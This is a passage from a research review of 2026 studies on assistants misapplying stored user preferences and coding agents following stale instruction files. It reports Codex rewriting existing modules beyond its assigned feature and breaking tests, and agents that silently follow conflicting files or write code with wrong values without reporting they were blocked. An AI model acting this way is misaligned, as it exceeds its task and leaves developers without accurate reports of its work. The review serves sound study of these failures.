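| Kimi K3 | 24.0% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.8% | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
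| GLM-5.3 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.1% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.6% | 23.0% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28.4% | 20.3% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24.9% | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Most models ignored a preference more often than they misapplied one when choosing a reply, but when writing their own they usually used the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending ordinary coffee for the user with little credit, but wrote an answer advising the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

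The scoring for written answers may be too harsh on careful assistants. Lu and colleagues excluded any pair in which an answer offered two options without choosing one, but an assistant that can't tell what the user wants should sometimes offer both. They excluded between 74 and 216 pairs per model, either for this reason or because an output was unusable. Even if all of these had counted as successes, every model would still have handled fewer than 30 percent of the pairs correctly. However, the situations are synthetic, and a single model judged the written answers.

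A better search of the user's memories wouldn't solve this problem. In another test, a filter that checked whether the preference was relevant to the situation accepted it for both situations in 98.6 percent of the pairs. A preference for hand-poured coffee is relevant to any question about coffee, including one from a user who can't afford it.

### Which causes have researchers tested?

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated why models can recognise an unsuitable preference and still use it. They tested several open models, partly on the formal messages from Yoon and colleagues. When they asked the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, only to decide which preferences applied, it correctly rejected 99 percent of the unsuitable ones. But when it wrote the messages, a judge gave them an average of 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected the unsuitable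 preferences.

The researchers then measured the decision itself. Just before a model labels a preference "Apply" or "Suppress", it assigns a probability to each word, and the difference between their logarithms gives a score:

s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

The model leans towards applying the preference if the score is positive and towards suppressing it if the score is negative. Jang and colleagues compared three prompts, which asked for the decisions alone, the decisions followed by the fixed phrase "Task completed.", or the decisions followed by a personalised answer. They took the scores before the model wrote any answer.

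Just announcing that an answer would follow raised the scores, but the models remained about as good at telling suitable preferences from unsuitable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suitable preference scores 3 and an unsuitable one −1. If the announcement adds 2 to both, they score 5 and 1. The suitable preference still scores higher, but the model now applies both. Subtracting 2 from every score would correct the error. When the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from the scores, the models misapplied fewer preferences and still used most of the suitable ones. This is good evidence that the raised scores are one cause of misapplied preferences in the models they tested, though they didn't test the large commercial ones.

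More reasoning before answering doesn't seem to be enough. When Yoon and colleagues switched reasoning on in two families of models, the models used more preferences of both kinds. Jang and colleagues gave another model a larger reasoning budget and saw almost no change. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that a model may treat the preference as a requirement and use its reasoning to find ways to satisfy it. The advice to visit another coffee shop seems to be an example.

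Position in the context has had little effect where researchers have varied it. Lu and colleagues moved the memories from the system prompt to a user message or to earlier turns of the conversation, and the models misapplied preferences about as often when choosing a reply. Cutting the list from 16 memories to five didn't help consistently either. For coding agents, the evidence is less direct. The user's request came last in Huang and colleagues' pilot, but models followed it no more often than the conflicting rule in the project file, so the latest instruction doesn't always prevail. But moving a rule from the project file to the request changes its source as well as its position, so the pilot can't separate the two effects. McMillan moved an instruction around within the instruction files and found no detectable effect, though no request contradicted that instruction.

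None of these experiments varied emphatic wording alone. Claude Code introduces instruction files with a forceful demand to obey them and Codex doesn't, yet Xu and Wu found that both usually followed a file that contradicted the code. The demand therefore can't be necessary for that result. It could still make an agent more likely to follow the file, but this comparison can't show whether it does, because the two agents also ran different models.

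Telling a model when to use its memories has a clearer effect. The added instruction in Yoon and colleagues' experiment cut the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro misapplied preferences from 86 to 13 percent. Lu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that separated whether a preference is true of the user from whether it applies to the task. With that prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations in 54 percent of its written pairs, down from 71 percent, and got both right in 26.8 percent, up from 17.9 percent. But when choosing replies under this prompt, seven of the eight models also ignored more preferences that did apply.

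The way models learn to rank instructions is a plausible cause of these results, but the experiments don't test it directly. The project file and the request both reach the model as user messages, so equal rank would explain why they tied in Huang and colleagues' pilot. That wouldn't explain why the system prompt did no better, since developers train models to rank it higher. For memories, Yoon and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for following preferences and rarely teaches them not to apply one. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model that differed only in this part of their training.

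## How often do instruction files fall out of date?

A project can contradict its own instruction file even when the user's request doesn't. A line is stale if it was correct when written but is no longer true. When researchers checked the names of files, folders and functions in instruction files, only about one in a hundred were stale. But a file can contain dozens of such names, so a larger share of projects has at least one stale line. Nobody has measured how often conventions such as "Report warnings and status messages with print()" go stale, because they are much harder to check.

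### How a correct line becomes false

The simplest way for an instruction file to fall out of date is for a file or folder it mentions to move. The AGENTS.md of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` on 14 July 2026 and have since edited AGENTS.md twice without updating the command. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) traces this line and two others like it. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the name of a file that had moved remained through 13 later edits. In aghub, an outdated folder location remained through four, although a second instruction file in the same repository already gave the new one. These cases show that someone can edit a file repeatedly without checking the rest of it, but they don't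 show how common stale lines are, because the researchers went looking for them.

An upgrade can have the same effect. Supabase, which makes a database platform, upgraded its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, according to Xu and Wu, a skill file in the repository still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns. A skill file isn't strictly an instruction file, but the AGENTS.md in Codex's repository also went out of date. For 24 days, it included an instruction to update a document that the developers had already deleted. The maintainers later corrected both files. Supabase and Codex are large, active projects, and Codex itself reads AGENTS.md, so neglect or unfamiliarity with these files can't be the whole explanation.

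A team can also drop a convention. If the inventory team replaces `print()` with `logging` throughout its program and forgets to update the instruction file, the line about `print()` becomes false, even though `print()` still exists in Python and code that uses it still runs.

These mistakes last because nothing fails when they happen. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, point out that compilers and automated tests check code continually, while documentation stays current only if someone remembers to update it. If pyflow's developers had broken an import when they moved the tests, they would probably have found out the next time they ran the tests, but the outdated command in AGENTS.md has no effect until a person or an agent uses it.

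### Checking names against the code

Treude and Baltes tested whether DOCER, an existing checker built for README files and wikis, could find such lines without changes to its rules. DOCER extracts all text in an instruction file that looks like a code element, such as a function name, a constant or a file path. It searches for each element in the source code from when the developers first added the instruction file, and in the current code. If an element appears in the earlier code but not in the current code, DOCER counts it as stale.

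The check covered 356 repositories, drawn at random from 4,420 public ones with instruction files. Of the 18,048 names it could confirm in the original code, 230 (1.27 percent) had since disappeared. These stale names were in 82 repositories, or 23.0 percent of the sample (95 percent confidence interval 18.8 to 27.2). At least half of the affected repositories had only one. For example, a Microsoft project's Copilot instructions mention a library, `tsyringe`, that the project no longer contains.

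The checker misses some stale names and flags others that are not stale. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be stale, 12 to be false alarms and 6 to be unclear. The false alarms came from patterns so broad that they also matched ordinary English words. If such errors were spread evenly, at least about 15 percent of the repositories would have a genuinely stale name.

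The checker can also miss outdated references. It discards any name that it finds in neither version of the code, so it misses names that were wrong from the beginning and functions that developers added after the first version of the file, mentioned in a later edit and then deleted. It also can't tell whether a surviving name still means what the file implies. If one forgotten script in the inventory program still calls `print()`, the search finds the word and the line passes. The guidance about React 18 would probably pass too, because the code still refers to React throughout. Treude and Baltes therefore treat 23.0 percent as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate of how common the problem is.

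### Checking descriptions of the architecture

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked two kinds of statement about how a project is organised. A path claim names a file or folder, as in "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`". A dependency rule restricts which parts of the program may use which other parts or libraries. The sample was 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects, as they stood in early 2026.

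A program checked the files' 41,090 path claims and could not find 5.3 percent of the paths in the repository. The first author reviewed 180 of these missing paths and found that only 76 were real errors. Many of the others were never meant as paths in the repository, and some were placeholders or folders that the software generates when it runs. Ghimire and Damian therefore estimate that 2.2 percent of path claims are wrong, with an interval of 1.9 to 2.6 percent. The corresponding figure for READMEs is 3.5 percent, which they regard as similar, given the uncertainty.

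They then checked each file's history to find out when the errors arose. About 56 percent of the wrong paths had never been right. Some belonged to a layout the team had planned but not built, some to files that had been renamed before anyone wrote the line, and some seemed to be invented. The other 44 percent had once been correct but had gone out of date.

Of the 44,732 claims in the history that started out correct, including some that developers later deleted, 2.6 percent became stale during the study. By the end, developers or their agents had removed or corrected 61 percent of the stale claims, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The other 39 percent were still wrong and had been for a median of 59 days.

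The researchers followed the typical claim for only 1.7 months, so they could hardly observe a path that becomes stale after a year. The paths that went stale usually did so soon after someone wrote them, with a median of 20 days where the date was known, but the short follow-up must account for part of that. About one claim went stale for every 100 claims followed for a month. If that rate held, a project with nine path claims, the median in the sample, would acquire roughly one stale path a year and would probably fix it.

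The two studies found similar rates of stale items among those they checked. If 64 percent of the names that DOCER flagged are really stale, the rate is about 0.8 percent for names, compared with about 1.0 percent for paths. The share of repositories with at least one stale item differs more, at 23.0 percent for names and 6.8 percent for paths, largely because DOCER checked an average of 51 names per repository. Both studies drew their projects from a dataset that Galster and colleagues had collected, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were independent.

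### Rules that the code never followed

Dependency rules gave a very different result. To find them, Ghimire and Damian searched the files for sentences with words such as "never" and "import". A language model picked out the real rules and translated them into a form a program could check, and the first author reviewed every translation. This left 184 rules in 115 projects. The program then looked for imports (statements that load other code) that broke a rule, both on the day the rule was written and at the end of the study.

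The program flagged 51 rules as broken on the day they were written, and the first author confirmed 33 of these, which is 18 percent of all the rules. The true share is probably higher, since the program missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. Only 4 rules held at first and were broken later. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

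Most of these rules probably aren't mistakes. In one project's instruction file, the developers banned imports of Material UI, a library of ready-made interface parts, and wrote that they were "actively removing" it. The project had 132 of these imports when they wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study, so they were evidently removing them. In another project, the number of forbidden imports stayed at 107. That team may have meant the rule only for new code, or may have lost interest in it, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

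The earlier worked example assumed a 5 percent chance that the code would contradict a convention still in force. If the chance were 18 percent, as it was for new dependency rules, the probability that the line about `print()` still holds would rise from 0.18 to 0.44. The comparison is rough, because a single forbidden import was enough to break a dependency rule, while the inventory program used `logging` everywhere. Still, a mismatch between a rule and the code is weaker evidence of an outdated rule than it might seem, especially if the mismatch is as old as the rule.

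### What an unedited file shows

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that developers had committed 73.8 percent of AI configuration files once and never changed them. The percentage is of 1,046 files, which came from only 217 of the repositories because the rest had none. Besides instructions, the files also include tool settings, definitions of specialised agents and reusable commands, which may need fewer changes than instructions do. The data cover about 14 months, up to February 2026, so files added in the last few weeks had little time to change.

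Studies of instruction files in public repositories found much more editing.

| Study | What it counted | Never edited after creation |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files of all kinds in company repositories | 73.8% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | AGENTS.md files | 40.6% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Copilot instruction files | 40.2% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | CLAUDE.md files | 33.0% |
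| Ghimire and Damian | Instruction files in open-source projects | 38% |
| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md together, in popular repositories | about 20% |

The last figure probably reflects, in part, the popularity of the repositories and the way edits were counted. Zarzycki included only repositories with at least 1,000 stars and counted a pair of files as edited if either file was. Nobody has compared company and public repositories using the same kind of file over the same length of time, so it's unclear how much more companies neglect their files.

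In the study of 2,303 files, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues counted an average of about six commits for each CLAUDE.md, four for each AGENTS.md and three for each Copilot file, including the commit that created the file. In their sample of 100 later edits, most added instructions, only 32 revised an existing instruction, and 8 just tidied the file. The typical commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words.

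The edits also came close together, with a median gap of about one day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and about three days for Copilot's file. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues take this as evidence of active maintenance, but the gaps between edits don't include the time since the last one. A file with four edits in its first week and none in the following year would still have a median gap of a day or two. So both descriptions could be right, if many files are edited often when they are new and rarely afterwards.

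An instruction file that has never been edited may still be up to date. In the projects that Ghimire and Damian studied, 38 percent of files had never changed, but only 6.8 percent of projects still contained a path that had become stale. Even if all those projects had left their files unedited, roughly four in five unedited files would have had no stale path. The code they described had not moved, at least during the short time the study covered.

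It is also unclear how much upkeep affects code quality. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 27 percent if the project had AI configuration files and by 53 percent if it had none. But the study did not distinguish neglected files from carefully maintained ones, and teams that write such files may be more disciplined anyway. Determining how agents respond to outdated lines requires experiments.

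A two-year-old build command is still correct if the build hasn't changed, while pyflow's test command became wrong in one day. A line about a dropped convention can become wrong gradually, as when a team replaces its `print()` calls one file at a time over several months.

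## What do coding agents do with an outdated instruction?

Coding agents usually follow an outdated instruction about how to write code, even when they have noticed that the existing code does something else. If the instruction gives an outdated file path or test command, they often try it, find that it doesn't work and finish the task another way. The evidence comes mainly from three experiments published between August and November 2026.

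### Writing new code the old way

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules and a passing test suite. The existing code consistently followed one set of conventions, and the instruction file prescribed another. The agent had to add a feature, which involved four or five choices between the two, such as whether to use `print()` or `logging`. The request described only what the feature should do.

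The choices covered 16 kinds of convention. For each kind, the file prescribed one option in about half of the projects and the opposite option in the rest, so a model biased toward `logging` would have matched the file in some projects and the code in others. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol attempted every project twice unchanged and twice with a sentence added to the user-level file giving the existing code precedence, for a total of 320 runs.

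Without the extra sentence, the agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent) and the code in 4.2 percent. The remaining choices matched neither. The table shows the results for each agent.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code, with the sentence | Codex | Codex, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
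| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Both agents mostly followed the file for 14 of the 16 kinds of convention. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it in fewer than half of its choices. A function that stores money differently from the rest of a program can produce wrong totals, which may have given Claude Code a stronger reason to match the code, but Xu and Wu didn't test this.

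Besides writing new code in the old style, Codex changed existing modules to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The task was only to add a feature. The tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. Xu and Wu restored the original test files after each run, so an agent couldn't pass by editing the tests. In one project, Codex replaced a named set of values called `Column` with plain strings, as the file prescribed, and the project's tests could no longer import `Column`.

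These projects were harder than most real ones because the file was wrong about every choice that Xu and Wu scored. A real file may have one outdated line among many correct ones, although an agent might notice that single line less often. But the projects were also easier because their code was completely consistent, so an agent that looked at it had no trouble working out what the project did.

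### Noticing the conflict and following the file anyway

Claude Code reported the conflict in all but one of its runs without the sentence, but 86.2 percent of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it concluded that the code was at fault and listed four modules that used `logging` and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md".

That conclusion would have been reasonable in a team that had just adopted a new convention. The request didn't mention conventions, and the agent was working unattended, so it couldn't ask. It wrongly assumed that the file was current. The agent's report gives a developer a chance to correct the file, but it comes after the agent has written the code, and somebody has to read it. In 60 of its 80 runs, though, Codex followed the file and didn't mention the conflict.

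Agents also proceed despite conflicts that don't involve instruction files. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied runs in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then acts without resolving it. In one task, the agent had to work out how several variables influence one another, given that nothing influences U. Its algorithm produced two links pointing to U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed both links without investigating why they had appeared.

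A judge model flagged 16 of 44 runs by one agent as acknowledging a conflict and then ignoring it. Of those 16 runs, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. With a second agent, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Counting words such as "but" and "however" predicted failure about as well as the judge did, and Pandya and colleagues don't claim that the judge identified the pattern correctly. The results suggest that acknowledged conflicts often precede failure, but don't show that ignoring them caused it.

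### A wrong standard compared with no standard

Every project Xu and Wu built had an instruction file, so their experiment can't show how agents would have written the code without one. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues included that comparison in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026). Their project had ten conventions on which the code and a written standard, STYLE.md, could disagree. One was whether to store money as a whole number of cents or as a floating-point number, which can introduce small rounding errors. Another was whether to record times with a time zone.

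Each trial had twelve tasks, and the agent received the next one only after finishing the current one. This kept it from reading all the tasks at the start and writing every answer from one template. The existing code used the better form of each convention. The researchers ran ten trials with a standard that agreed with the code, ten with no standard and ten with a standard that prescribed the worse form.

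| Written standard | Decisions scored | Share written in the better form |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| None | 1,065 | 33% |
| Prescribes the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

The agent did worse with the wrong standard than with none, because the wrong standard stopped it from making the third of decisions it would otherwise have got right. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That follows when the whole file is wrong, as it was in this experiment. But by the same figures, a file would do better than no file if more than a third of its lines on such choices were correct, assuming every mistake matters equally. A team with one outdated line would do better to correct or delete that line and keep the rest.

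The agent could see the better form throughout the existing code and still used it only 33 percent of the time, so agents don't reliably copy a convention just because the existing code uses it. This is a good reason to write conventions down. It also means deleting an outdated line may not be enough to make an agent's code match the rest of the project.

In a related set of 39 trials, the standard and the code contradicted each other on either four or all ten conventions. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision. This held for three models in one harness and in a second harness with a different design. It also held whether the standard prescribed the better or worse practice, so the agents weren't simply writing what they thought was good code. Unlike Codex in Xu and Wu's experiment, none of them edited the existing code to remove the contradiction.

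### A sentence that gives the code precedence

Xu and Wu's remedy is a single sentence in the user-level file. When a repository's documentation disagrees with its existing code, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

With this sentence, 91.4 percent of choices followed the code, up from 4.2 percent, an increase of 87.2 percentage points (95 percent interval, 83.6 to 90.9). The rewriting stopped, and the runs took slightly less time and slightly fewer tool calls. Both agents could evidently work out the project's real conventions from its code but had not acted on them.

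The sentence contains two requests, to give the code precedence and to report inconsistencies, and the experiment didn't test them separately. Codex seldom mentioned a conflict when the sentence was absent, and the request to report inconsistencies may have prompted it to look for them. A shorter version that only gave the code precedence might therefore work less well.

A more serious limitation is that the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If the inventory team has just recorded a switch to `logging` in AGENTS.md but hasn't converted its old modules yet, an agent that obeys the sentence will add more `print()` calls that the team will also have to convert.

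How much this matters depends on how often the code is right when it disagrees with the instruction. Xu and Wu's rates give a rough estimate if we assume that agents would choose the same way whichever source was right. The table applies the rates to 100 disagreements.

| Disagreements in which the code is right | Correct choices without the sentence | Correct choices with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
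| 80 of 100 | 21 | 73 to 75 |
| 50 of 100 | 47 | 46 to 50 |
| 20 of 100 | 73 | 18 to 25 |

In the first row, for example, agents without the sentence would get 80 × 0.042 + 20 × 0.901 ≈ 21 choices right. The last column gives a range because 8.6 percent of choices made with the sentence didn't follow the code, and some of these may have matched neither source. If all mistakes are equally bad, the sentence helps when the code is right in more than about half of the disagreements.

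Nobody has measured how many broken conventions were broken from the start and how many only later. Among the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian checked, the code had broken far more from the start than it came to break later. If conventions follow the same pattern, telling an agent to follow existing code would often mislead it, although it might still see the intended practice elsewhere in the code. The danger is clearer in the project whose developers banned Material UI while their code still imported it in many places. An agent told to follow existing code there could reasonably have added another import.

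The sentence could also weaken rules that have nothing to do with the age of the code. If AGENTS.md bans writing customers' addresses to the log and an old module does it anyway, the documentation and the code disagree, but the team is unlikely to want an agent to repeat the violation. Following the code would also have made the result worse in the trials where Mohammadi and colleagues wrote the better practice into the standard.

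Xu and Wu suggest that makers of coding agents could put the same rule in the system prompt, where it would reach every user. The rule would then also apply to every team in the middle of a migration. A narrower version could tell the agent to follow the file when it marks a convention as new or concerns security, but nobody has tested one. Asking the agent to report inconsistencies is much less risky, because a developer benefits from hearing about a conflict whichever source is out of date.

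### Why the file prevails

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to models learning to rank instructions above tool output. The instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. They therefore predicted that agents would follow an outdated file even after noticing the conflict, and that the sentence would reverse the outcome because it reaches the model as an instruction too. Both predictions held.

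The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. An agent might follow the file because it assumes the team is migrating, or because it treats any written rule as a clearer sign of what people want than the existing code. In either case, it could still notice the conflict and follow the file, and it would still change its behaviour once the user told it that the code takes precedence.

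It is also unclear whether the trained ranking covers this case. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a dataset from OpenAI for teaching the ranking to models. They define the ranking by going through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest and keeping a set of acceptable responses. If *B* is the set so far and *C* is the set of responses that satisfy the next source's instructions, then

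new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and *B* otherwise

An instruction from a lower-ranking source counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranking one. In the inventory project, the line about `print()` allows only responses that use `print()`. The file `inventory.py` calls `logging` but contains no instructions, so it doesn't change which responses are allowed, and the low rank of tool output doesn't affect the result. The model should therefore use `print()`.

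OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also assigns authority levels only to policies and instructions. A function call in a source file is neither, so the ranking doesn't settle a conflict between that code and an outdated instruction. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) likewise describes the ability to separate instructions from data as related to deciding which instruction prevails, but not part of it. Agents may follow outdated files because they treat the file as instructions to obey and the code as information, regardless of how each source is ranked.

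The training tasks also differ greatly from this situation. In a typical task, a higher-ranking message tells the model to produce valid JSON (a structured data format) or keep a PIN secret, and an attacker writes a lower-ranking message to make the model break that rule. None of the task types Guo and colleagues list involves an instruction that has become false. They also trained GPT-5 Mini, which Xu and Wu did not test. Models may well apply what they learn from such tasks to outdated conventions, but that is an inference.

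Mohammadi and colleagues' results complicate the explanation further. Coding agents don't normally load a file called STYLE.md at launch, so the agents in their trials presumably opened both it and the code with a tool. Both would then have arrived as tool output, yet the agents always followed the document. However, the task prompts in the three-way comparison included an instruction to reread the document, which may have given it some of the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the outcome depended on authority, the written form or the order of reading.

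The remedy, a sentence in the user-level file, worked even though that file loads before the outdated project file in both Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, and Codex. If the later of two conflicting instructions always prevailed, the agents would have followed the project file. They probably followed the sentence because it explicitly covers disagreements between documentation and code.

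A direct test would give the same model the same outdated line in different ways, such as in AGENTS.md in some runs and in a README that the agent opens by itself in others. It could also paste the existing code into the user's message. If the file's advantage disappeared when both sources arrived the same way, Xu and Wu's explanation would have much stronger support.

### The test command that ran no tests

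Mehtiyev and colleagues tested what agents do with the three outdated lines they had traced: pyflow's test command, aghub's procedure for adding a component and cog's location for a source file. Each refers to a place that has since moved. The researchers put 22 small bugs into the three projects and asked agents to fix three versions of each, one with the outdated line unchanged, one with it corrected and one with it removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, attempted every version five to seven times, for 732 runs in total.

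In one of the pyflow tasks, the researchers had reversed a condition in the code so that one test failed. Sonnet searched for the relevant code, read it and made the correct edit, as it did in all three versions of the project. To check the fix, it then ran the documented command, `pytest tests/ifds`, but that folder no longer existed, so pytest stopped with an error without running any tests.

The error was easy to miss because the agent had sent the output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. When commands are joined this way, the shell normally reports whether the last one succeeded. `tail` had succeeded, so Claude Code recorded a successful call, although the printed text showed that no tests had run. The agent needed two more attempts to run the real tests. It needed one call to check the fix with the corrected line, and two with no line.

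In 64 of the 80 runs with pyflow's outdated command, the agent made at least one call that ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with that command, the first check after the fix ran no tests, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. In 16 runs, Haiku made the problem harder to spot by discarding the error messages.

The table shows how many runs used the outdated path.

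| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether an agent used the outdated line depended largely on the task. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, so nearly every agent tried the test command. None of the cog tasks required the file that had moved, and no agent looked for it. In aghub, agents given a vague bug report went to the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function and gave its current location, Haiku went to the outdated folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20.

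Removing an outdated line worked less well than correcting it. When aghub's instructions didn't mention the old folder, agents still guessed it from the structure of the code in 20 runs. With no test command in pyflow's instructions, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, which took as many tool calls as recovering from the wrong command.

### The cost, and why it continues

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. With the outdated test command, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run, 7.8 instead of 5.8. This estimate is exploratory and would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons the researchers made. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. In aghub, the outdated procedure added about two calls per task for both models when the bug report was vague, and almost none when it named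 the function.

Two calls are a small loss, but the agent loses them again whenever a task leads it to the outdated line. If 300 sessions used the outdated test command and each lost two calls, the project would waste 600 calls that a one-line correction could have prevented. Mehtiyev and colleagues didn't measure how often ordinary work leads agents to such lines, so the actual total for any project is unknown.

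Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs and still reached the right place in 130 of them, typically within two calls and mostly by searching the repository. They mentioned the outdated path in the final reply in only 21 runs. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs when the bug report named the function, but in none of 20 when the report was vague. With the specific report, it usually came across the missing folder while checking its fix. With the vague one, it usually did so at the start, while reproducing the bug. An agent that runs into the problem early may consider it settled by the time it writes its reply.

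No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and none of the 21 replies that mentioned the outdated path suggested a correction. The request was only to fix a bug, and many developers would object if an agent also edited their AGENTS.md without asking. In 22 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of CLAUDE.md, often adding that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. But an agent could propose a correction without making it. Anthropic offers a command that looks for references to missing files and commands and suggests edits, but a user has to run it.

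Whether an agent reports a problem also depends on the model. Mohammadi and colleagues removed files containing values that the agent needed for its task. Claude Code reported that it was blocked in all eight trials with Opus, but in only two of eight with Sonnet. Codex with GPT-5 never reported this and instead wrote code with wrong values. A developer therefore can't assume that the instruction file was correct just because the agent reported no problem.

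### Why outdated conventions and outdated paths do different damage

An agent that uses an outdated path gets an error showing that the folder isn't there. It may overlook the error for a call or two, as it did in pyflow, but it can't finish checking its work until it finds the right folder. The outdated path mostly wastes effort and doesn't affect the finished code. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced exactly the same fix, whichever version of the instruction it had.

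An outdated convention, by contrast, produces no error that would make the agent reconsider. If the inventory program has moved to `logging` and the agent adds a warning with `print()`, the program still runs and the warning still appears, so the outdated choice stays in the code. Passing tests don't rule this out. In its 80 runs without Xu and Wu's sentence, Claude Code passed every test but made most of its choices the old way.

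Some conventions can do more serious damage. If a program stores money in whole cents and a new function uses floating-point amounts, the totals may be slightly wrong, and a test with round numbers might not reveal the error. The Codex rewrites were more harmful but also easier to detect, because the project's own tests usually failed.

Outdated paths are also easier to find before they cause trouble, because a program can check whether a folder exists without knowing what the team intended. Somebody may still have to judge whether a missing folder is a mistake, but there is no doubt about where the files are now. When the code doesn't follow a convention in the instruction file, either one may be out of date, so a fixed rule that one of them always takes precedence will sometimes be wrong.

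An outdated convention also makes the code less useful as evidence, because each new `print()` call becomes part of the existing code that later agents read. After a few such changes, an agent told to follow the existing code would find both `print()` and `logging` in the inventory program and would no longer know which to use.

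## Can an assistant tell that a memory about a person no longer holds?

A coding agent can check the line about `print()` against the project's code, but an assistant that has stored "cycles to work every day" has nothing comparable to search. Most of its information about the user comes from what she has told it, so its best evidence that the memory is out of date is usually something she says later, often while asking about something else.

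People also seldom announce that a habit or preference has ended. A user who gives up cycling has no reason to tell her assistant. She stops asking about routes, but she might do that anyway once she knows the way. *EvoArena* (2026), a benchmark that includes changing preferences, attributes the changes to causes such as new experiences, constraints and routines. Its conversations only imply the new preference.

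Some facts expire without any new event. A memory that the user is training for a race in May is out of date in June, even if she never mentions running again. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) tests this kind of expiry separately, and bases a memory's proper lifespan on the person's history as well as the kind of fact. A new diet, for example, may last anywhere from two weeks to a lifetime, depending on the person.

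(A preference that still holds but doesn't suit the present request is a different problem, because the assistant should keep that memory and just leave it out of the answer.)

### When the user states the change

*LongMemEval* (2024) tests chat assistants on five memory abilities, including handling knowledge updates. In the knowledge-update questions, the user states a fact in one conversation and updates it in a later one, and the assistant has to answer with the updated fact. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that the benchmark asks only for facts that someone explicitly stated, and that published scores on the whole benchmark range from 68 to 85 percent.

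*From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) reprints the scoring instructions, under which the judge accepts an answer that repeats the old value as long as it also gives the required new one. That is reasonable for an answer such as "You used to live in Seattle, but now you live in Portland", but it means the test can't distinguish an assistant that has retired the old memory from one that still keeps both.

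### When the user only implies the change

In May 2026, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, introduced a harder test. Each of its 400 scenarios has an old statement and a new one that makes the old one untrue without contradicting it in words. In their notation, the new message *m_n* and the old belief *v_o* about an attribute *a* satisfy

*m_n* ⊨_K ¬*v_o*(*a*)

The first condition is that anyone with ordinary world knowledge could infer from the new message that the old belief no longer holds. The second is that no later message, including the new one, explicitly states the change, with wording such as "I no longer" or "actually, I now".

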